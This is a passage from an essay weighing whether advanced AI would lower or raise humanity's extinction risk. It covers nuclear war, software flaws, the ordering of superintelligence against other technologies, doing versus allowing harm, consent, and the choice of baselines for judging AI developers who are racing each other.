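Before superintelligence, AI could raise or lower pandemic risk overall, depending heavily on who has access to it. The case that AI would lower the risk is much stronger after superintelligence. A safe superintelligence might recognise a new pathogen within hours and design several defences at once, though it would still need factories to make them and governments willing to let it look for outbreaks.

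### Nuclear war

AI could make nuclear war less likely in several ways. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help inspectors monitor arms-control agreements, and that it might be less prone than officials to panic or misread an opponent. It might also help countries make binding commitments. A government that wants to disarm often can't, because it has no way to be sure that its rival will too. An AI that both sides trusted to check compliance could solve that problem.

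The same abilities could undermine nuclear deterrence. A country with nuclear weapons is hard to attack because some of its submarines and mobile missile launchers would survive and strike back. If AI could find them all, or build a missile defence that stopped whatever survived, a rival might think it could strike first without suffering retaliation.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make a successful first strike possible, because countries could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. AI might also help them hide their weapons better. But as Rendall and colleagues point out, the fear of such a strike is dangerous even if it is mistaken. A government that thinks it may lose its missiles has a reason to launch them early in a crisis.

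AI could also give leaders less time to think. If one side's forces react in seconds, the other side may feel it has to automate its own. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and several other governments have given similar assurances. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to such a rule. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to help it retaliate if its leaders were killed, and a weaker country losing ground today might want a similar system.

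Keeping a person in charge doesn't entirely solve the problem, because that person may rely on an AI's account of what is happening. The AI could have absorbed its designers' biases, or an enemy could have manipulated it. Kenneth Payne, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that an AI that assumed its opponents were perfectly rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

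A danger more specific to AI is a war to stop a rival from building it. If a government believed that another country was about to build a superintelligence and dominate the world, it might attack data centres first. Rendall and colleagues suggest this may not happen, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in the process and because the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 over a much smaller shift in power than a superintelligence could bring. The danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the most advanced chips, adds to the risk.

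AI is also harder to measure than missiles. Governments can count each other's launchers in satellite photographs, but they can't easily tell how capable a secret model is or whether it has already broken into their networks. Two countries could each believe they were ahead and go to war expecting to win.

AI development seems more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it, mainly because competition itself creates the dangers, while most of the benefits require rivals to cooperate. A joint international project would change this. A benefit that one country could get on its own, such as a better early-warning system, might also help if it made officials more willing to wait before launching.

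Whether a safe superintelligence would reduce the danger of war depends on what "safe" means. A system that reliably obeyed one government would be safe in the sense that it remained under control, but that government could use it to threaten or conquer others. The danger of war would end only if the system helped countries make peace or if one country became too powerful for anyone to resist. The second outcome might prevent extinction but leave the world under a permanent dictatorship.

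Even complete and permanent nuclear peace would have a limited effect on extinction risk. The nuclear specialists in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 at 0.55%. Peace alone would therefore offset an AI risk of about half a percentage point, though it might also save billions of people by preventing a war that humanity would survive.

### Software flaws

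Cybersecurity shows how AI can help both attackers and defenders and still leave people less safe for a time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown security flaws largely on its own and develop attacks that exploit them, even against well-protected systems. Defenders can use the same ability to find their own flaws first. A more capable model would simply make software safer if defenders repaired each flaw as soon as they found it.

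Fixing a software flaw usually takes longer than finding it. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw. Two months later, a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to disable computers around the world whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

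AI could widen this gap by speeding up only the first step. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in a month and the people responsible can repair 200 a month, so the repairs take five months. If attackers get a similar model three months into the repairs, 400 flaws will still be open. Defenders would need either a longer head start or AI that also speeds up the repairs. Speeding up repairs is easier in software than in biology because software fixes don't have to be manufactured.

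A cyberattack could contribute to a catastrophe, though it would not cause extinction by itself. An attacker might interfere with a nuclear warning system, or steal an AI model that its owner had withheld from the public because it could help with biological weapons.

### Whether superintelligence should come first

The strongest argument that AI would lower background risk is about technologies that don't exist yet. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that if people are going to develop several dangerous technologies, they should want safe superintelligence first, because it could protect them from the others. His main example of another dangerous technology was advanced nanotechnology, which would not protect them from superintelligence.

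Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the risk from engineered pandemics and other new technologies at about 8%. On these figures, the total risk is 10% if superintelligence comes first and removes the other risks, and 17.2% if it comes last.

McAleese replies that hurrying leaves less time to make AI safe. If the other technologies carry an 8% risk, the two orders are equally dangerous when the extra time cuts AI's risk from 10% to about 2%. If they carry a 3% risk, the extra time only has to cut AI's risk to about 7%. The lower the risk from the other technologies, the less safety research has to reduce AI's risk for waiting to be the better choice.

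The argument also assumes that AI development does not change when the other technologies arrive. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. That progress might include the weapons that superintelligence was supposed to arrive before. If AI brought forward half of the 8% risk, so that people faced it before anyone had a safe superintelligence, the total would be 13.6%. If AI brought all of it forward, the total would be 17.2% again, and humanity would have had no extra time to prepare.

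This is a serious problem for the argument, because AI that can speed up research will probably arrive before AI that can protect the world. AI already speeds up some research. According to Mowshowitz's account of Mythos 5.2, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that AI research inside Anthropic was going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would. People would therefore face research-capable AI first, then perhaps new weapons, and then superintelligence.

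How much danger this adds depends on the length of the gap. If superintelligence followed within a year, there might be little time for anyone to build the new weapons, but there would also be little time to make the superintelligence safe. A gap of twenty years would allow more safety research but leave people exposed to the risk from the new weapons for longer.

A long pause would also prolong the danger if companies stopped at a point where their models helped attackers more than defenders. Governments could reduce that danger by restricting access to the models already in use and using the time to work on defences. Pausing before models reached that point would avoid the problem.

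The case that AI would lower background risk is strongest for unforeseen technologies, because nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a weapon that nobody has imagined. These technologies make up more than a third of the total risk Ord estimates without AI. Much of the protection against known dangers doesn't require superintelligence. The last column of the table is necessarily speculative.

| Danger | Possible without advanced AI | Narrower AI could help with | Might need superintelligence |
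| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroids | Telescope surveys; deflection missions like DART | Finding asteroids in images; predicting the effect of an impact | Deflecting a very large asteroid at short notice |
| Supervolcanoes | Food stores; crops that tolerate cold | Forecasting eruptions | Preventing an eruption |
| Pandemics | Sewage monitoring; protective equipment; spare vaccine factories | Spotting outbreaks; designing vaccines and drugs | Stopping an unfamiliar engineered pathogen within days |
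| Nuclear war | Smaller arsenals; treaties; direct lines between leaders | Checking satellite images for treaty violations | Agreements that no rival could break |
| Cyberattacks | Backups; keeping vital systems off the internet | Finding and repairing flaws | Securing nearly all software before attackers adapt |
| Unforeseen technologies | Limits on plainly dangerous research | Scanning new research for warning signs | Anticipating and countering weapons that nobody has imagined |

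## Does it matter whether a risk comes from nature or from people?

With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, whether the danger is an asteroid or an AI. Someone who judges by total extinction risk would treat the two as equal. But only the AI risk exists because a company chose to put people in danger. If that choice matters morally, building an AI could be wrong even if it made humanity more likely to survive.

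From a developer's point of view, an extinction risk can come from nature, from other people or from the developer's own work. On both Ord's and the superforecasters' estimates, nearly all the background risk comes from other people, though asteroids are a convenient example of it.

If a risk is worse because people cause it, then most of the background risk is worse too, because people cause most of it. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, draws on Thomas Aquinas to argue that it would be a distinct moral failure for humanity to wipe itself out, because humanity would have failed in its purpose completely and forever, and would be guilty of pride for overestimating its control over its inventions. Nobody could make that charge if a volcano killed everyone. But Riedener treats humanity as a single agent, so a nuclear war would be as much humanity's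 fault as a disastrous AI. His argument is a reason to reduce every human-made risk. To condemn AI developers in particular, a critic has to show that creating a risk is worse than leaving alone a risk that somebody else has created.

### Doing harm and allowing it

Many philosophers think the moral reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) discusses a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route is a narrow path, and someone walking along it can't get out of the way in time. Most people think it would be wrong to run over the walker, even though the five will otherwise drown.

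A driver who ran over the walker would also be actively saving five people, so the difference between doing and allowing doesn't fully explain the case. MacAskill and Mogensen add the principle that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons to benefit them, even when the harm and the benefit are equal. Both principles count against building dangerous AI. A developer whose AI kills everyone has killed them, while a developer that builds nothing has at most failed to save them if a plague kills everyone.

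The distinction doesn't have to be absolute. Suppose someone counts each percentage point of extinction risk they create as w times as bad as a point they leave in place. An AI carries a risk c of its own and, if all goes well, cuts the background risk from b to b′. It is then acceptable as long as:

$$b-(1-c)\,b' \ge w\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \le \frac{b-b'}{w-b'}$$

When w is one, this is the net-change test, and as w grows without limit, it becomes the no-creation rule. The table shows the highest AI risk that someone could accept at values of w in between.

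| How bad it is to create a risk, compared with leaving one | AI that would halve a 10% background risk | AI that would end a 3% background risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equally bad | 5.3% | 3% |
| Twice as bad | 2.6% | 1.5% |
| Five times as bad | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Ten times as bad | 0.5% | 0.3% |

Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five apparently gives harm at least five times the weight of benefit. They should then reject the AI from the earlier example, with its 3% risk, even though it made humanity safer overall. But they needn't reject every such trade. The online essay *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* suggests that killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, whereas killing one to save billions is permissible.

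### Claims against being put at risk

Imposing a risk on someone can seem wrong even if no harm results. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering* (Knutsson, 2025) gives the examples of drunk driving and encouraging a small child to play on a cliff. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked whether people have claims against being put at risk as well as against being harmed. John Oberdiek, a legal philosopher, thinks they do, because a risk takes away safe options. If someone hides traps in a field, walkers can no longer cross it safely, even if they happen to miss every trap. On this account, an extinction risk is an extreme case, because nobody can move somewhere safer.

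Sven Ove Hansson holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that other considerations can override this right. Otherwise all driving would be ruled out, because every motorist puts pedestrians at some risk. He requires a justification for exposing each particular person, and a larger total benefit to other people may not be enough to justify it.

Knutsson says a risk is harder to justify if the possible harm is great, if the people exposed haven't agreed to it, if somebody else would get the benefit, and if that person also makes the decision. All four conditions apply to AI companies. Their founders and investors may become extremely rich, and they decide when to launch. They would also die if the AI killed everyone, which gives them some reason to be careful. But a founder who could gain a fortune has more reason to gamble than a person who shares only the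 danger, and also has a motive to believe that the danger is small.

The kind of benefit matters too. In Knutsson's example, a driver rushing a badly injured person to hospital is justified in putting pedestrians in slightly more danger than usual, but it would be wrong to drive like that just to make somebody's pleasure more intense. By this standard, an AI that would prevent pandemics is much easier to justify than one that would mainly make comfortable people richer.

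Courts often deal with reckless people by making them pay for the damage they cause. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be compensated, so any restraint has to come before the harm.

### Consent from eight billion people

Häggström points out that the choice to risk everyone's life has a precedent. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the risk and concluded that it was very unlikely, but still described further work as "highly desirable" in their report. The test went ahead that July without anyone asking the rest of the world. Physicists now know the atmosphere could not have ignited, but those in charge did not know that then.

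The established way to make a dangerous medical procedure acceptable is to explain the risks and let the patient agree or refuse. Häggström concludes that this could not work for AI. If each of eight billion people had a veto, one refusal would stop the project, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. If nobody has a veto, the process isn't informed consent in Hansson's view, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

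Häggström therefore proposes collective consent through democratic elections. AI risk would have to be a central issue in the campaigns, and voters would have to understand it. He thinks neither is true at present. He adds that companies would need this consent even if AI posed no extinction risk, because they expect AI to transform the job market and nearly every other part of society.

A vote would be much fairer than a decision by a few executives, but it would not solve the whole problem. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so an American election would leave out most of the people at risk. Even a worldwide referendum that approved AI by 60% to 40% would expose more than three billion people to a danger they had voted against, or would have voted against if they were old enough. Majorities often impose smaller risks on minorities, for example by approving an airport,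 but people who dislike the airport can at least move away.

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon who is certain that a bypass is in the patient's interest still needs permission to operate. The patient takes the risk and gets the benefit, and another patient can refuse the same operation. Launching superintelligence is more like operating on everybody at once, including those who have refused. Doctors may operate without permission on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, but that exception doesn't fit here because most people are able to give or refuse consent.

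A defender of AI could instead appeal to what people would agree to if they understood the choice. This works fairly well for an AI that makes everyone safer, since each person has a reason to say yes, but badly for one that raises extinction risk in return for longer lives. Bostrom's own formula implies that old people should want a much earlier and riskier launch than young people, so no launch date would suit both.

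Nobody consented to nuclear weapons or engineered viruses either, so a supporter of AI might object that a ban would expose them to those dangers without their consent. The usual answer is that a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to refrain from operating. That answer depends on the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it.

### Why the source might not matter

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, sees little use for the distinction here. She grants that causing something may sometimes be worse than allowing it, but she doesn't find the difference important for human extinction, and she discusses the two interchangeably. Her paper takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that only harms to people count as reasons for rejecting one, namely pain, early death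 and psychological trauma. Those harms could be just as bad in a plague that governments failed to stop as in a disaster that a company caused. (Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that people who might never be born could have claims too. That would make extinction worse, but it would do so whatever the cause.)

She discusses the distinction only in passing, and a contractualist could disagree with her. People might reasonably reject a principle that lets companies gamble with their lives for profit, but they might also reject one that forbids any risky attempt to protect them.

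The online essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* challenges the distinction from the victim's point of view. Someone about to die has no obvious reason to prefer a death that others allowed to one that others caused. A good reply in ordinary cases is that the victims are different people, and the walker on the path can object to dying so that five strangers can live.

Natural and human-made extinction risks threaten the same people. Suppose an asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and killing everyone, and an attempt to push it aside has a 3% chance of going wrong and killing everyone. I expect almost anybody would want the attempt, since it raises their own chance of survival from 90% to 97%. Yet someone who gave human-made risks five times the weight of natural ones would have to refuse, because they would count the 3% as 15%. This suggests that much of the resistance to killing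 one person to save five comes from the unfairness of sacrificing the one.

MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm that points the other way. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Each resident is as likely as any other to be the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance raises everyone's chance of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to run it. If they are right, making everyone safer is not enough to justify doing harm.

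But the ambulance will eventually kill a particular pedestrian so that other people can live. An AI that killed everyone would leave no survivors to benefit from the deaths, and an AI that worked as hoped would protect everyone. The asteroid is the closer comparison, at least for an AI meant to make people safer. If the AI would mainly make its owners rich, or extend only some people's lives, the objection to sacrificing some people for others applies again.

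The distinction is also weaker for governments than for companies. A company that doesn't make vaccines has no particular duty to stop a plague, but a government has a duty to protect its citizens. If it let a preventable plague kill them, it could hardly excuse itself by saying that it hadn't made the virus. This duty could support a government AI project, but the project would also endanger people in other countries, whom the government has less duty to protect and who have given it no mandate.

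A government that bans AI is also acting. Holding back someone who is about to throw a rope to a drowning swimmer is even worse than declining to throw one yourself, and if AI would save people, a ban would be more like holding back the rescuer. Supporters of a ban should therefore base their case on the danger of AI itself, not on the idea that a ban merely leaves things as they are.

### Creating a risk to stop somebody else's

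Most background risk comes from other people rather than from nature, which often makes it harder for developers to decide whether to build a dangerous AI. They may believe that if they don't, a less careful rival will.

MacAskill and Mogensen describe a case in which this excuse seems to fail. A dictator wants to buy weapons to murder civilians, and if one arms dealer refuses to sell them, he will buy the same weapons from a competitor. Intuitively, the dealer should still refuse, even though the civilians will die anyway. MacAskill and Mogensen use the case to show that someone can do harm through another person's free choice. It also shows why "somebody else would have done it" is a poor defence when the result would have been just as bad.

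A developer may have a stronger defense than the arms dealer. Suppose a careful company's AI carries a 10% extinction risk, a rival's carries 30%, and launching the careful one first would stop the rival. The launch would lower everyone's risk by 20 percentage points. People who think creating a risk is twice as bad as leaving one in place could accept this, because twice 10% is still less than 30%. The launch becomes unacceptable to those who think creating a risk is more than three times as bad.

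The case for the careful company launching depends on its launch stopping the rival. If both companies launch, the total risk is 37%, higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Even someone who cares only about the total risk should want at least a 26% chance that the careful company's launch would prevent the other one. Each company may also believe it is the careful one. Both can then use the same argument to justify building, and each gives the other a reason to hurry.

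Another problem is that a project can outlast its original reason, as the Manhattan Project did. The United States began it largely because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the bomb was nearly finished and the government wanted to use it. The first test took place two months later.

Risks from other people differ from natural ones because people can change their minds and make agreements. So a developer who plans to forestall a dangerous rival should first make a serious attempt to get both of them to stop.

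### Whether a ban on imposing risk forbids everything

MacAskill and Mogensen's main argument is that the ordinary rules against doing harm would forbid almost everything people do. It starts with a trip to the supermarket to buy milk:

1. The driver slightly delays other people in traffic. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.
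2. A different child is therefore born, who grows up to affect other people and to have different children. Within a few generations, the trip has changed a large part of the population.
3. Some of these new people will cause fatal car crashes that would not otherwise have happened. Other crashes won't happen, because the drivers who would have caused them were never born.
4. The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than lives saved. But if harms count for more than benefits, the expected deaths outweigh the lives saved, and the milk is far too small a benefit to make up the difference.

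The safest course would be to do as little as possible, perhaps by sitting motionless at home. Taking a trip away from home has been compared to rolling a pair of magic dice that pay the player a dollar but are about as likely to kill a stranger as to save one. Most people who believe in rules against harm would say that nobody should roll the dice.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion is absurd and take it as a reason to doubt the rules that lead to it. To avoid that conclusion, anyone who objects to AI because it imposes a risk needs a rule that forbids the AI but allows getting the milk.

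If we ignore risks below some probability, that limit has to fall as the number of possible victims rises. MacAskill and Mogensen argue for this with the example of a button whose chance of killing one person is just below the limit. Someone is about to press it for a small benefit, then learns that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. Surely this should make them reconsider. When the possible victims are the whole of humanity, the limit may be so low that the risks from everyday actions exceed it.

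The blog post *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) reports another possibility, suggested by the philosopher David O'Brien, which is to limit the strictest rules to harm that someone intends or uses as a means to an end. The shopper may then buy milk, because they don't intend any car crashes. The post points out that this is a large concession, because the driver on the path doesn't intend the walker's death either. The concession would be even larger for AI. No developer intends its AI to kill everyone, so the strictest rules wouldn't apply to the developer either. Critics could still say that the danger outweighs the benefits, but they could no longer give special weight to the developer having created the danger.

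MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to permit actions meant to improve the very long-term future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. They admit that this is extremely demanding, since it would leave little room for anything else. It also reverses the original objection, because building an AI would be permissible if it was likely enough to help humanity survive, while driving to buy milk might not be.

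I think critics of AI do better to limit the rule to harms that somebody can specifically foresee. AI researchers can name a disaster that building advanced AI makes more likely, even though they disagree about how it would happen, whereas a shopper can't name one that the trip makes more likely. Not knowing the mechanism doesn't excuse causing the harm. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, a magician's box contains millions of unknown parts, and pressing its button will leave a man in the front row dead. Anyone who presses it has killed him, even if they don't know how the box works. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that there is a sensible line between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm. Some cases would certainly be hard to classify, but a risk that experts put at around 10% is clearly foreseeable.

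### The asteroid deflection dilemma

Protection against a natural danger can also create a human one. In the 1990s, some scientists wanted to develop ways of pushing asteroids off course. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro argued in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994) that anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

They estimated that an impact large enough to disrupt civilisation happens about once every 500,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 5,000 in any century. Harmless asteroids that people could steer into the Earth pass by far more often. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids roughly a kilometre across that cross the Earth's orbit, and about one per century would pass close enough to redirect. One of them, 1991 OA, could be redirected in 2070 with nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons, not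 much more than the largest bomb ever tested.

Sagan and Ostro thought that about 2,000 such asteroids existed. If astronomers found them all, a suitable one would come along roughly every five years, or 100,000 times as often as a natural catastrophe. If people misused 1 in 100,000 of these opportunities, they would cause such impacts as often as nature does. Sagan and Ostro called the real chance of misuse unknown, but thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk. They gave the example of Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive.

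Sagan and Ostro recommended looking for asteroids but not yet building anything to deflect them. Six telescopes could find more than 95% of the dangerous ones within 30 years for $300 million. Astronomers would probably spot a threatening asteroid decades before it hit, leaving time to build a defence. Comets from the outer solar system were an exception because they might give only a few months' warning, but Sagan and Ostro thought a defence against them would be unaffordable and would create even less acceptable risks.

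The physicist Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, wanted to build and test nuclear defences straight away. Morrison (2009), in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth*, recalls that Sagan and Teller disliked each other intensely but both supported a survey.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that Sagan exaggerated the danger. An asteroid would be a poor weapon for most governments, because it would take months or years to arrive, everyone could see it coming, and it might devastate the attacker too. Hitting a small target with an asteroid is also harder than making one miss Earth, and a defender could push it away again. Someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would find a biological weapon much cheaper.

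Sagan and Ostro had already accepted that aiming was harder, but not by a factor of ten or more. They also worried about fanatics, who wouldn't care that the weapon was indiscriminate. Founders Pledge's point about cheaper weapons answers that worry better, and it makes deliberate misuse look unlikely for now. Founders Pledge also accepts that the danger could grow if people settle other planets, since a colony on Mars could attack the Earth without harming itself.

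Governments have mostly done what Sagan and Ostro recommended. They have found most of the large asteroids, and NASA has tested deflection on a small one, but nobody keeps a fleet of spacecraft ready. *Planetary Defence*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, describes how more than 40 organisations and individual astronomers share their observations through an international warning network. Representatives of 18 space agencies also plan possible missions together, though national governments would decide whether to launch one. Open Forum's *Planet wars* proposes giving a group of leading countries the sole right to move asteroids. Sagan and Ostro had dismissed the idea of leaving the technology to the United Nations as unrealistic.

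Waiting can leave too little time to prevent a disaster. In a 2021 exercise, experts imagined finding an asteroid six months before it hit central Europe. They concluded that no space mission could be ready in time, so they could only plan for the disaster. The imagined asteroid was probably about 160 metres wide, large enough to kill hundreds of thousands of people but not to threaten humanity.

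Sagan and Ostro compared the probabilities of the natural and human-made risks and thought that asteroid deflection technology might raise the total. Their argument doesn't assume that human-made risks are morally worse than natural ones. Someone who cares only about total risk could therefore oppose a technology designed to prevent a catastrophe, if other people might misuse it.

Their advice to wait for a specific threat is less useful for engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which might come with only weeks or minutes of warning. But misuse is a more serious worry with AI than with asteroids. Redirecting an asteroid takes rockets, nuclear weapons and years of work in plain sight, whereas someone who steals an AI model can copy it in secret.

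## Lower than what? Choosing the baseline

The careful company in the earlier example makes everyone safer if its launch stops a more dangerous rival. If the rival would have agreed to stop anyway, the same launch makes everyone less safe. The company creates the same risk in both cases, so applying the net-change test requires choosing what to compare the launch with.

### Five possible baselines

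People who argue about AI use at least five baselines, often without saying which:

1. The world as it is now.
2. A world in which no one builds advanced AI.
3. A world in which this developer stays out while its rivals continue.
4. The best option open to this developer.
5. The best option open to all developers together.

The world as it is now is hard to use as a baseline, though it seems the most natural choice. Nobody can keep the world as it is, and on its present course rivals continue developing AI. The baseline also changes with every release. If each new model raises this century's extinction risk by half a percentage point above its level the day before, ten releases add five points, even though each one adds only half a point when compared with the present.

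The argument that not building AI also carries risk uses a world in which no one builds it as the baseline. Developers more often compare themselves with their rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. He argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. This gives a careful developer a reason to take part that doesn't depend on the risk from nuclear weapons or plagues.

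### A worked example

The following figures for extinction risk this century are invented:

- 4% if no one builds advanced AI
- 6% if all developers proceed cautiously together
- 12% if everyone else races and a company called L stays out
- 11.5% if L joins the race

L's own systems account for 2 points of the 11.5%. The other 9.5 points come from its rivals and from background risk. Without L, those sources would have contributed 12 points. So L adds 2 points of risk and removes 2.5, perhaps because its rivals copy its safety methods.

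| Test or baseline | Risk to compare with 11.5% | Effect of L joining | Verdict on L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added-risk test | None needed | Creates 2 points | Fails |
| World as it is now | No figure | Unknown | None |
| No one builds | 4% | 7.5 points higher | Fails |
| L stays out, rivals continue | 12% | 0.5 points lower | Passes |
| Best option open to L | 11.5%, if it can only join or stay out | No difference | Passes |
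| Best option open to all developers | 6%, or 4% if they could all agree to stop | 5.5 or 7.5 points higher | Fails |

L's defenders and critics could agree on every number in this table and still disagree about L. Its defenders would say that L lowered the risk of extinction by half a point, while its critics would say that L took part in something that nearly tripled that risk.

L's defence doesn't depend on background risk. If that risk were 3 points lower in every scenario, L would reduce the total from 9% to 8.5%, the same half-point improvement. Evidence about asteroids or nuclear war therefore cannot support a company's case if its real argument is that others will build AI anyway.

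L's defence also depends on a very small difference. Forecasters disagree about background risk by a factor of a hundred, so nobody could tell a 12% risk from an 11.5% risk with any confidence. An error of one point in either figure could reverse the verdict, whereas the verdict that L fails when compared with joint caution would hold even with an error of five points. Even if the figures were exact, anyone who counts creating a risk as more than 1.25 times as bad as leaving one in place would reject L's defence.

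At 6%, joint caution is much safer than a race but more dangerous than building nothing. A supporter could reply that a century is too short to judge by, since a safe AI might keep removing other dangers long afterwards, as in Binder's timing model. They could also argue that some government or company would eventually build advanced AI, so a world without it is not a realistic option.

A sensible baseline is one that the people making the decision could bring about. L cannot choose for its rivals, so it can reasonably take some of their behaviour as given. That reasoning does not apply to a government that regulates all the companies, or to a meeting of their chief executives, because either could choose for all of them.

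### How every company can be right and the result still bad

L's rivals may be able to make the same argument. The table gives a version with only two companies, A and B, again with invented numbers.

| | B builds | B stays out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A builds** | 11.5% | 12% |
| **A stays out** | 12% | 4% |

If one company is building, the other lowers the total risk by half a point by building too. Each can truthfully say that the world would be more dangerous if it alone dropped out. But if both dropped out, the risk would fall by 7.5 points.

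Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two people shoot a third at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the victim worse off, given what the other did, but together they killed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The AI companies have a better excuse than the shooters, because things would get slightly worse if one company dropped out alone. Parfit's principle therefore gives A a weak reason to drop out by itself but a strong reason to try to get both companies to stop.

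If the companies care only about total extinction risk, that should be fairly easy. Once both have stopped, neither has a reason to start again, because building alone would raise the risk from 4% to 12%. Each only needs enough confidence that the other will stop too. If they have to decide at the same time, A should stay out unless it is at least 94% sure that B will build, because A gains much more if both stop than it loses by leaving B to build alone.

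Agreement is difficult because companies also want money and influence. A company that would accept an extra eight percentage points of extinction risk for the profits of being first has a reason to build no matter what its rival does. Agreement is also harder with more companies. If ten companies each independently had a 95% chance of keeping a promise to stop, the chance that all ten would keep it would be about 60%.

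A company that says it builds advanced AI only because its rivals do should therefore build carefully, be willing to stop if they stop, say so publicly, and let outsiders check.

### Dangers that the developer helped to create

The 12% risk if L leaves now might be partly L's own doing. Suppose the risk from the race would have been 9% if L had never existed, but L's first product led its rivals to hire more researchers and buy more chips. They would keep both if L left now. L can still say that staying lowers the risk from 12% to 11.5%, but its involvement as a whole has raised the risk from 9% to 11.5%.

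A man who sets fire to a house and then sees a child at the window should rescue the child. His baseline for deciding what to do next therefore has to include the fire, even though he started it. But he can't count the rescue as making up for the arson, because without him the child would have been safe.

Similarly, it may be right for L to stay in the race even if it was wrong to enter. When deciding whether to stay, L should include the danger it has already caused in its baseline. But people deciding whether to praise L, trust its judgement or make it pay for damage should compare the present with a world in which L never entered.

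Rules that companies adopt in advance should also use the earlier baseline. Otherwise a company could start a race, wait for others to join, and then cite their behaviour as a reason to continue. Making the race more dangerous would also make it easier for the company to show that its own careful participation was an improvement.

L also can't treat its own future choices as fixed. It might say that if it doesn't release a model this year, commercial pressure will lead it to release a worse one next year, but L can decide not to release the worse model. Its rivals' choices are different because L has less control over them, though it still has some.

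The 11.5% figure assumes that L's entry makes the rest of the world safer by 2.5 points overall. If L's entry also made rivals rush and cut corners, adding one point of risk from their systems, the total would be 12.5%, and L would have made things worse even by its preferred comparison. The rivals would be responsible for their own carelessness, but anyone who judges by total risk has to count that added point as an effect of L's decision.

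Countries face the same problem. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They worry that if the United States started racing to build it, China would race too. If so, the United States would have helped create the baseline it used to justify racing, and American officials would probably take China's response as proof that they had been right.

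### Target risks and countervailing risks

Environmental and medical regulators dealt with similar questions long before anyone asked them about AI. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener call the danger that a decision is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger that the decision increases the "countervailing risk". For example, chlorine kills the germs in drinking water that cause cholera and typhoid, but it reacts with plant matter in the water to form chemicals that may cause cancer.

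Graham and Wiener classify these tradeoffs by whether the two dangers are of the same kind and affect the same people. If L builds an AI to prevent a rival from causing extinction, they would call this a "risk offset", because both dangers are the extinction of everyone. If a company accepts a higher extinction risk to cure diseases, they call this a "risk transformation", because the dangers are different and some of the people who would bear the new one would never have received the cures. A risk transformation is harder to justify because nobody can decide whether the trade is worthwhile by comparing two probabilities of the same event.

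Their most useful advice is to look for options that reduce both risks before trading one off against the other. For example, a water company can filter out much of the plant matter before adding chlorine, so that the water contains fewer of the harmful by-products and the chlorine still kills the germs.

L might have an option like this. By joining the race, it removes 2.5 points of risk from the rest of the world, perhaps mostly through safety methods that other companies copy. If it instead became a research institute that built no advanced AI and still removed one of those points, total risk would fall to 11%. That is lower than if L joined, because L would create no risk of its own. The institute would need to keep only a fifth of L's influence on safety to do as well as joining. If it kept more than that, joining would fail by comparison with L's best option, though it would still pass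 by comparison with simply staying out.

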